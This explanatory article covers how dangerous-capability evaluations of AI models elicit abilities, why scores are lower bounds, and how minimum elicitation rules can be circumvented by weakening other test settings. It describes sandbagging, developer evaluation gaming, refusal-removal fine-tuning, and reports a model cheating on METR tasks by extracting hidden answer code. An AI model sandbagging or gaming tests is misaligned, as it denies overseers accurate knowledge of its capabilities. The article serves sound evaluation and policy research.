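# Minimum elicitation levels in dangerous-capability evaluations, and how they can be circumvented through other test settings

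## Dangerous-capability evaluations and elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or designing a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The results depend partly on how testers work with the model, because a model that fails a task when asked once in plain words may complete it when given better instructions, software tools and more time to work. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities in this way. A minimum elicitation level is the least elicitation that a rule, company policy or test protocol accepts for a result to count. A developer can circumvent this minimum by meeting its wording while weakening another test condition that it leaves open.

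### How an evaluation works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. First, the testers work out how the model could cause harm. Second, they design proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that draw on the same abilities as the harmful act. For example, a tester might plant a flaw in a practice server and see whether the model can exploit it. Third, they try to get the model to do these tasks. Fourth, if the model can do them, the result triggers an action, such as holding back the release or stopping training until the developer has dealt with the risk. Some evaluations measure how much the model helps human participants with a harmful task, called human uplift.

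The action usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or restricts release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The company defines thresholds at which misuse could occur and maps each one to a score on a set of tasks. Crossing a threshold triggers both security and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations make it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy). Deployment mitigations make it harder to reach the dangerous ability through the product, for instance by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by limiting access to vetted users.

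Shah and colleagues write that they would typically use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, and that it therefore needs no mitigations. A low score supports this argument and saves the developer money and time, so the testing behind it deserves closer scrutiny than the testing behind a high score.

Developers test their own models and may also use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to using independent external evaluators alongside their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as an existing one or they search and fail to find anyone qualified. Governments also run tests, including Britain, which has a team at its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Early lessons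 from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the team has been growing since November 2023 and aims to inform governments about the safety of the most advanced systems.

### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a test server, this shows that it can break into such a server, unless the answer was leaked or the scorer was faulty. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the instructions may also have been unclear, or it may have run out of computation one step from the end or declined to try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but cannot, with present methods, establish upper bounds.

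Their example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. A project called Naptime then put different software around the same model, which exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

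Let *e* be the full set of conditions under which a test takes place, *s(e)* the model's average score under them, and *E* the collection of all such sets that someone could plausibly bring about once the model is available. The number that matters for safety is the maximum of *s(e)* over *E*. A test under conditions *e₀* in *E* yields *s(e₀)*, which cannot exceed that maximum, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe the maximum directly, because it would require trying every member of *E*, and *E* grows whenever someone publishes a better technique.

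Successes also need some scrutiny, because a model may have seen the solution in its training data. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, advises evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they discard a high score. Performance on a proxy task may also differ from performance on the real one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real operations are not drawn from a standard set and may allow approaches that the testers never tried.

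Failure to elicit a capability is some, though weak, evidence that the model lacks it. Weeks of failed attempts by a skilled team count for more than one failed prompt, and some early evidence suggests that additional effort brings diminishing returns. When METR (2024) compared agents built on GPT-4, most of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. METR's further work on prompts, tools and computation added a gain too small to be statistically significant. But METR tried a limited set of techniques on models that are now several generations old, and even then it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

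### What elicitation consists of

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model can do, so that testers can measure the full range of abilities that someone could likely attain. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the common techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They give it tools such as a command line, or generate several answers and keep the best. They build a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. They may also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. It also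 says that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, which makes it hard to base a rule on them.

Under-elicitation is testing a model with too little elicitation, so that the score understates what the model can do. Recognising it takes judgement. METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works across tasks, such as when a bug cut off the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of unused token budget. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the usual unit for measuring how much computation a model has used.) A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another.

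Testers following the METR guidelines repair spurious failures or count those runs as successes. They still count real failures as failures after an honest attempt to remove them. A low score due largely to unrepaired spurious failures is therefore a sign of under-elicitation. METR acknowledged that it based these categories on experience and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

### The settings of a test

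A test setting is any condition of a test that can change the score. Developers disclose some of the settings they use. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and "pass@5" results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 credits the model if any one of five attempts succeeds.

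| Test setting | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions and any general advice to the model | A formatting bug cuts off part of the task description (METR) |
| Inference budget | The computation the model may spend on a task | 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need (METR) |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets | One success in five tries is enough (Future of Life Institute) |
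| Tools | Programs the model can operate | A command line, a Python interpreter or the internet (UK AISI) |
| Scaffold | The software that organises the model's work | At each step the agent proposes eight actions and takes the one that a second model rates highest (METR) |
| Fine-tuning | Further training before the test | A small amount of training is likely to remove ethical refusals (METR) |
| Model version and safeguards | Which variant the testers use, and with which protections switched on | A "helpful-only" version, which has no training to refuse harmful requests (*Code of Practice*) |
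| Access | How much of the model's workings the testers can see or alter | Testers see the model's written reasoning and internal activations as well as its answers (*Code of Practice*) |
| Time | How long the testers have to prepare, run and analyse the test | At least 20 business days for most evaluations (*Code of Practice*) |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success | A run that failed only because of a spurious fault counts as a success (METR) |

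The effect of each setting depends on the others. The scaffold with eight proposed actions used roughly twice as many tokens as METR's simpler ones for the same number of steps, so supplying it with a tight token budget could lose some of its benefit. An agent that checks every step for mistakes can also run out of tokens before it finishes. A rule that specifies only one row of the table leaves the tester free to choose the other nine. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration.

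### Two purposes of elicitation

How much elicitation is enough depends on what the testers want to rule out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes, which share some techniques but have different standards of success. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get a model to do for a harmful end by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do if something in its deployment inputs triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not.

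In evaluations of human misuse, the testers stand in for the attackers. Redwood Research imagines a red team (people who play the adversary) of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. In the notation above, the testers choose an *e₀* at least as strong as anything the attackers could arrange, so *s(e₀)* is an upper bound for those attackers. As an exception to the lower-bound argument, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if the testers outperform the attackers, perhaps with the help of fine-tuning and model versions that the public cannot obtain. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. The testers' advantage also disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, and no red team can stand in for every researcher who will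 later work on an open model. For models that stay on secure servers, Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as techniques improve.

In generalization-bounding elicitation, testers have no human opponent to measure their efforts against. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for harm a model might cause autonomously, testers must get close to the true limit of its abilities, and they see no way at present to justify the claim that testers have done so. One difficulty is that a model can learn from documents it reads while working, so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from them.

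Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* commit to matching both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the expected context of use, including equivalent tools and scaffolds. Matching the misuse actors' abilities corresponds closely to human-bounding elicitation, but matching the context of use covers only part of the other purpose, because a test with the product's normal tools could still miss behaviour that a rare input would trigger.

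### Under-elicitation and sandbagging

A model can also lower its own score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Redwood Research describes this as a strategy of appearing safer than it is. Signatories to the EU Code commit to minimising under-elicitation and, as a separate item, deception by the model during evaluation, with sandbagging as the example. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead applies the word "under-elicitation" to a shortfall caused by the model's own strategic behaviour. In either case, a dangerous model may reach users without the safeguards it needs.

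Under-elicitation by testers and sandbagging by the model need different remedies. If testers supplied too few tools or too small a budget, they can add more and run the test again, and a reviewer with the records can see what was missing. A sandbagging model may fail however good the tools are, and it may do so only on the few tasks that matter most. Redwood Research discusses fine-tuning the model on tasks that call for the dangerous ability, so that training penalises underperformance, and then measuring the ability on separate tasks. That works only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and if training scores a poor effort lower than a real one. Minimum elicitation levels therefore mainly address under-elicitation by testers and developers, because requiring a certain budget or tool does not ensure that the model tries.

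Some cases are close to the line between sandbagging and under-elicitation. A model that refuses a dangerous task because it was trained to be cautious is underperforming, but not strategically, and a tester who leaves the refusals in place and records a lack of ability has under-elicited it. Deliberate tampering is harder to classify. METR notes that outside evaluators may worry that a developer has altered a model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the relevant ability. The test results could look just like sandbagging, but the developer intends the failure, so it counts as developer-caused under-elicitation. METR calls this evaluation gaming and argues that active elicitation makes such gaming harder. It also suggests trying the evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a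 password, to see whether the procedure brings the ability out.

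## How much each test setting changes the result

A developer who wants a low score can lower it only by changing settings that the rule leaves open. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far the score could fall. Nearly all of them strengthen one setting of an ordinary test and report the gain, which is also the amount a tester would lose by going back to the weaker setting. Many use public benchmarks of mathematics, programming or puzzle-solving. The cyber and biology tests are the closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

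*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that a measured success rate depends on the whole configuration. A clean experiment on one setting would therefore change only that setting and hold everything else fixed. Few of the experiments below fully meet this standard.

### Inference budget

The inference budget is the most studied setting. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models. Both gave models much larger budgets than usual on a selection of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), AISI also used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run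 so the model can continue.

Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Success rates rose by roughly the same absolute amount each time the budget doubled, so halving the budget lowers the success rate by that amount, and cutting it to a twentieth lowers it by a little more than four times as much. An average run at AISI's full limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Most of the expense of a full evaluation comes from running many tasks several times each. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

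A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models on AISI's cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The same model would therefore cross a capability threshold of a full working day only at the larger budget.

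Small token budgets distort the horizon this much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time a human would take. Tokens grew roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Agents therefore run out of budget first on the hardest tasks, while still getting a full attempt at the easy ones. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

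Experts' difficulty ratings only loosely predict how many tokens an agent will use on an individual task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the two on 500 software tasks and found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Some tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A tester who sets each task's token budget from its human completion time will therefore give too few tokens to some tasks that look easy.

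Outside cybersecurity, the benefit of a larger budget ranges from large to almost nothing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks using the same scaffold, with five runs per task and feedback condition. It compared performance at each benchmark's usual published budget and at a larger one. It also let the models submit answers repeatedly within a run and measured the gain over the first submission.

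| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
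| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The last two columns overlap because resubmitting uses tokens, so adding them together would double-count. The FrontierMath average comes from 12 problems and is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the usual budget, which is already millions of tokens. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, it reported an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code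 or testing an exploit. On the cyber challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A budget that was nearly sufficient for one generation of models can therefore leave much of the next generation's ability unmeasured.

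### Repeated attempts

Allowing more attempts raises the score even if the model becomes no better at any single attempt. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding at a task on each try, and the tries are independent, then all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 23% chance of solving it within five tries and a 92% chance within fifty. Failing a few tries is also weak evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time will still fail five such tries in a row about 5% of the time.

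The formula applies to one task at a time and gives the wrong result if a tester plugs in an average over many tasks. Suppose a model has a 40% chance per try on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 20%, from which the formula predicts 89% after ten tries. The true figure is just under 50%, because the model fails half of the tasks however many times it tries. Evaluators avoid this error by estimating pass@*k* separately for each task and then averaging. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021. Given *n* recorded runs with *c* successes, it computes the chance that *k* runs drawn at random from them include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

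The other weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent. If a missing program makes a task impossible in the test environment, every attempt will fail for the same reason. Dependence is more useful between attempts within one run, because the model can learn from its mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it was not. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, the same feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

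Someone must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best submission. When they instead scored the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. An attacker who gets into a server knows that the attempt worked, but someone holding ten different laboratory protocols may have no easy way to find the correct one. Pass@*k* is therefore closer to the real threat for cyberattacks than for laboratory protocols.

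Real attackers also face limits on how often they can try. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach a 75% success rate. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system. The right number of tries, *k*, therefore depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent.

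### Scaffold

The largest recent scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark that does not test for danger. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

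ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
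| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The better harness was also cheaper at every level. A rule that measured elicitation by money spent would therefore rank the weaker test higher. The most expensive run used the Standard harness with no reasoning and scored 35.2%. Higher spending went with lower scores here, probably because a model that has not understood a game keeps making moves.

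OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gave one score for both changes together, so the effect of each is unclear.

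OpenAI looked for this problem because the original score seemed implausibly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A developer has less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, since a shared, minimal interface lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. But that interface can under-elicit every model. For a safety decision, the higher score matters more if users or attackers could build something like the better harness. The Naptime result described earlier shows that scaffolds can matter as much in a cyber test.

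### Tools, refusals and fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it. Anyone can alter a model once its weights are public, so testing only the released version would reveal little about the worst case. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and simulated one by retraining the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful outputs.

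The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including one that required finding errors planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line, security software and a browser.

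Biology scores rose substantially on several tests. On one set of free-response questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser, and only part of it to greater biological ability.

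The same approach achieved very little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser did not help either, because the retrained model chose not to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate successful solutions) and having the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four points.

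Leaving the refusals in place would thus have hidden most of the model's performance on the free-response biology questions but none of it on the cyber challenges. The browser would likewise have mattered in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. Ranking these settings by importance makes little sense without specifying which danger the test concerns.

The weak cyber result is not strong evidence that fine-tuning cannot help. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and a fairly small training set, and they acknowledge that better scaffolds might have raised the model's scores. Many of the model's failures came from poor time management, trouble operating tools and giving up too early, and some of these resemble what METR calls spurious failures. OpenAI had also trained the model extensively to use tools before the study, which probably left less for further training to bring out.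 OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it.

### Scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

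METR calculated the result in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in each case. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it drew on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

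Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the test is meant to measure programming ability, since the model did not do the work. But it can understate what the model could have done, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task properly. In a cyber evaluation, finding a way into the hidden test files would itself be some evidence of the ability being tested. Testers therefore need to decide how to score cheating before they see the results, or at least report the score under each method.

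Plain mistakes can also make scores wrong. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues also used, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some automatic checks rejected valid solutions. One required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. After repairs that focused on the checks, success rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, and individual agents' scores on the whole benchmark changed by up to 12 points.

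The repairs hardly changed the order of the 19 agents, so a reader who only compared models would have noticed little. But a capability threshold depends on the score itself, and 12 points could decide whether a model crosses it. The two weakest agents lost accuracy after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the faulty checks had mainly hidden successes by agents strong enough to solve them.

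### How the settings combine

If two settings affect the score independently, strengthening both might raise it by the sum of their separate gains. Their effects might instead multiply, so that each setting raises the score by the same proportion regardless of the other. The settings might also partly substitute for each other, so that improving one reduces how much the other can add. And one setting may have no effect until the tester changes another.

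Buchanan and colleagues found that extra time can make up for a weaker harness. They ran OpenAI models with two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2, first with the normal time limit and then with up to 32 times as long. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex, but the longer limit closed the gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower, and with the normal limit, more than half of all failed attempts across the agents tested ended because time ran out. A developer could therefore lower a model's score by 20 or 30 points by choosing the slower harness, unless the rules also guaranteed ample time, which would remove most of the effect.

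ARC Prize's results are similar. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter. The better harness may have provided the same benefit as extra reasoning, but the model already scored 98% with it and had almost no room to improve. Both settings might matter on a harder test.

AISI's budget of 50 million tokens would be of limited use to a model that loses track of its earlier work, and compaction only helps in runs long enough to need it. On some tasks, a larger budget also helps more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it was not. A developer could therefore comply with a rule on token budgets and still lose much of the benefit by switching off compaction or withholding feedback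 that a real user would have.

More computation at inference can make up for less computation in training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs roughly 25 times as much inference to perform equally well. By this estimate, a tester who cuts inference to one twenty-fifth makes a model perform about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. This is only a rough average. The ratio differs between tasks, larger models gain more from each token on long and difficult tasks, and every model eventually stops improving with more tokens.

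Few experiments vary settings together, mainly because testing each combination costs money. The ten settings listed earlier form 45 pairs, and testing every combination of a weak and a strong version of each would require 1,024 configurations. McFadyen and colleagues varied models, benchmarks and feedback together but used one scaffold throughout their main experiment. ARC Prize varied harnesses and reasoning effort together for a single model. Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit for only some of their agents because of the cost. None of these experiments varied scaffold, budget and fine-tuning together in a test of dangerous capabilities. If five weakened settings each lowered a score by 10%, together they would lower it by 41% if their effects multiplied, but by as little as 10% if they all caused failures on the same tasks. A regulator cannot determine from existing measurements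 which to expect.

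## Ways to set a minimum elicitation level

A minimum elicitation level can be set in five ways. It can require a certain amount of input, such as tokens or money, or a procedure for testers to follow. It can require testers to match what a likely attacker could do, or to match the best known methods. It can also require a particular result and let testers choose the method. Company policies, METR's guidelines and the EU Code contain examples of all five, usually in combination.

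When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, build new software around it and run it as often as they can afford, and the developer cannot take it back. If the developer instead offers the model only through a monitored interface, it can watch for dangerous requests, block accounts and withdraw the model. Ordinary users then cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals, but someone who stole the weights could.

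### A fixed input

An example protocol that METR published in March 2024 tests whether a model could carry out substantial harmful tasks on its own. For each task, the model's token budget should be worth at least twice the cost of the human labour required. If a task takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, the labour costs $2,000, so the budget should be at least $4,000. AISI's most expensive run, with 50 million tokens, cost less than $60, which at the same wage would satisfy METR's rule only for tasks of up to about 18 minutes. The budget is an allowance, so a model that finishes early or gives up will spend less.

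A budget tied to wages should stay useful for longer than a fixed number of tokens. If computation becomes cheaper, the same sum buys more tokens, which suits newer models that can use them. In AISI's cyber tests, a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens would have captured less and less of what each new generation of models could do.

Anthropic (2023) set the minimum as a share of training cost in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined a capability threshold that called for stronger protections. A model crossed it by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse, or by showing early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Abilities counted whether the model showed them immediately or someone could reach them with post-training techniques "corresponding to less than 1% of the total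 training cost". These were the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompting.

The 1% figure determined which abilities counted, but did not require testers to spend that much. For the tests, Anthropic wrote only that it was important to use something close to its best elicitation techniques. A tester could therefore have spent 0.01% of the training cost without breaking any explicit minimum, though the result would have been poor evidence about what spending 1% could achieve.

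Setting the minimum at a percentage of training cost offers the least protection for inexpensive models, because an attacker's budget does not shrink when the model is cheap. For a model that costs $100 million to train, 1% is $1 million, but for one that costs $5 million, it is $50,000. This is a serious weakness for models with open weights. The adversary that Wallace and colleagues simulated for gpt-oss had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, more than 1% in either example. Hardly any user could do $1 million of additional training through a monitored interface, so a minimum at that level is generous for those users. But Anthropic was also concerned about theft, and wanted to avoid underestimating what a malicious actor could do with a stolen model.

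Anthropic also fixed some smaller inputs. In its autonomy tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the evaluation threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time so that it succeeds far more often. By the formula for pass@*k*, a model with a 10% success rate on a task has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so the rule would still miss about a third of such tasks. For its separate tests of safeguards, Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic.

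Anthropic has since moved away from numbers of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a substantial update. The main sections of the version that took effect in July 2026 contain neither the 1% figure nor any other minimum elicitation level. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to share what it finds. It says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

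This wording lets Anthropic adopt better methods without rewriting its policy, but it gives outsiders little to check. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments, which don't specify an amount of elicitation. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports can criticise weak testing directly, but Anthropic guarantees a review of a report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and also omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

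### A required procedure

METR's elicitation guidelines specify steps instead of amounts. Testers use one set of tasks, the development set, to improve the agent, and keep another, the test set, for the final score. They then proceed as follows:

1. They fine-tune the model, at least enough for it to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They give it the best scaffold available, which must at minimum let it reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that performs best.
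2. They run the model on the development tasks and identify the main causes of failure. They fix every spurious failure and make a good-faith attempt to remove the real ones.
3. For each tradeoff, they either improve the agent without tailoring it too closely to the development tasks, or commit to correcting that kind of failure wherever it occurs, including in the final test.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they meet the stopping rule.
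5. They run the test set. When a spurious failure occurs, they fix it and run the task again, correct it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures.
6. They put a reference model, such as GPT-4, through the same procedure to see whether its score is reasonable. They then write a report on the results and any warning signs.

METR lets testers stop improving the agent once they have fixed all spurious failures on the development set and addressed every major type of failure. Because an agent may keep failing in new ways, testers can also meet the second condition by addressing the five most important causes of failure, if fixing those reveals new types of failure.

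Suppose an agent fails mainly because it refuses, loses its notes, reasons wrongly about encryption, struggles with its browser and spends too long checking its work. The testers remove the refusals and work on the other four problems. The agent now gets further into each task and starts failing because it misreads network logs. The testers are allowed to stop there, even though solving this problem might raise the score again. If the new failures came from a bug in the prompt, the testers would have to continue, because METR treats bugs as spurious failures.

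Some failures are hard to classify as spurious or real. METR suggests that an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure caused by the model's habits. Such failures also recur and mostly go in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes a task is easier than it is has a bad habit that a little training could correct. METR counts it as a real failure if a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use.

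METR's choice of five is an informed guess. The rule also depends on how testers group failures. They could split "loses track of earlier information" into three causes instead of counting it as one, and a single weakness would then use up most of the list. METR expects third parties to review the classification by reading transcripts of the failed runs, which takes more skill than checking a token count.

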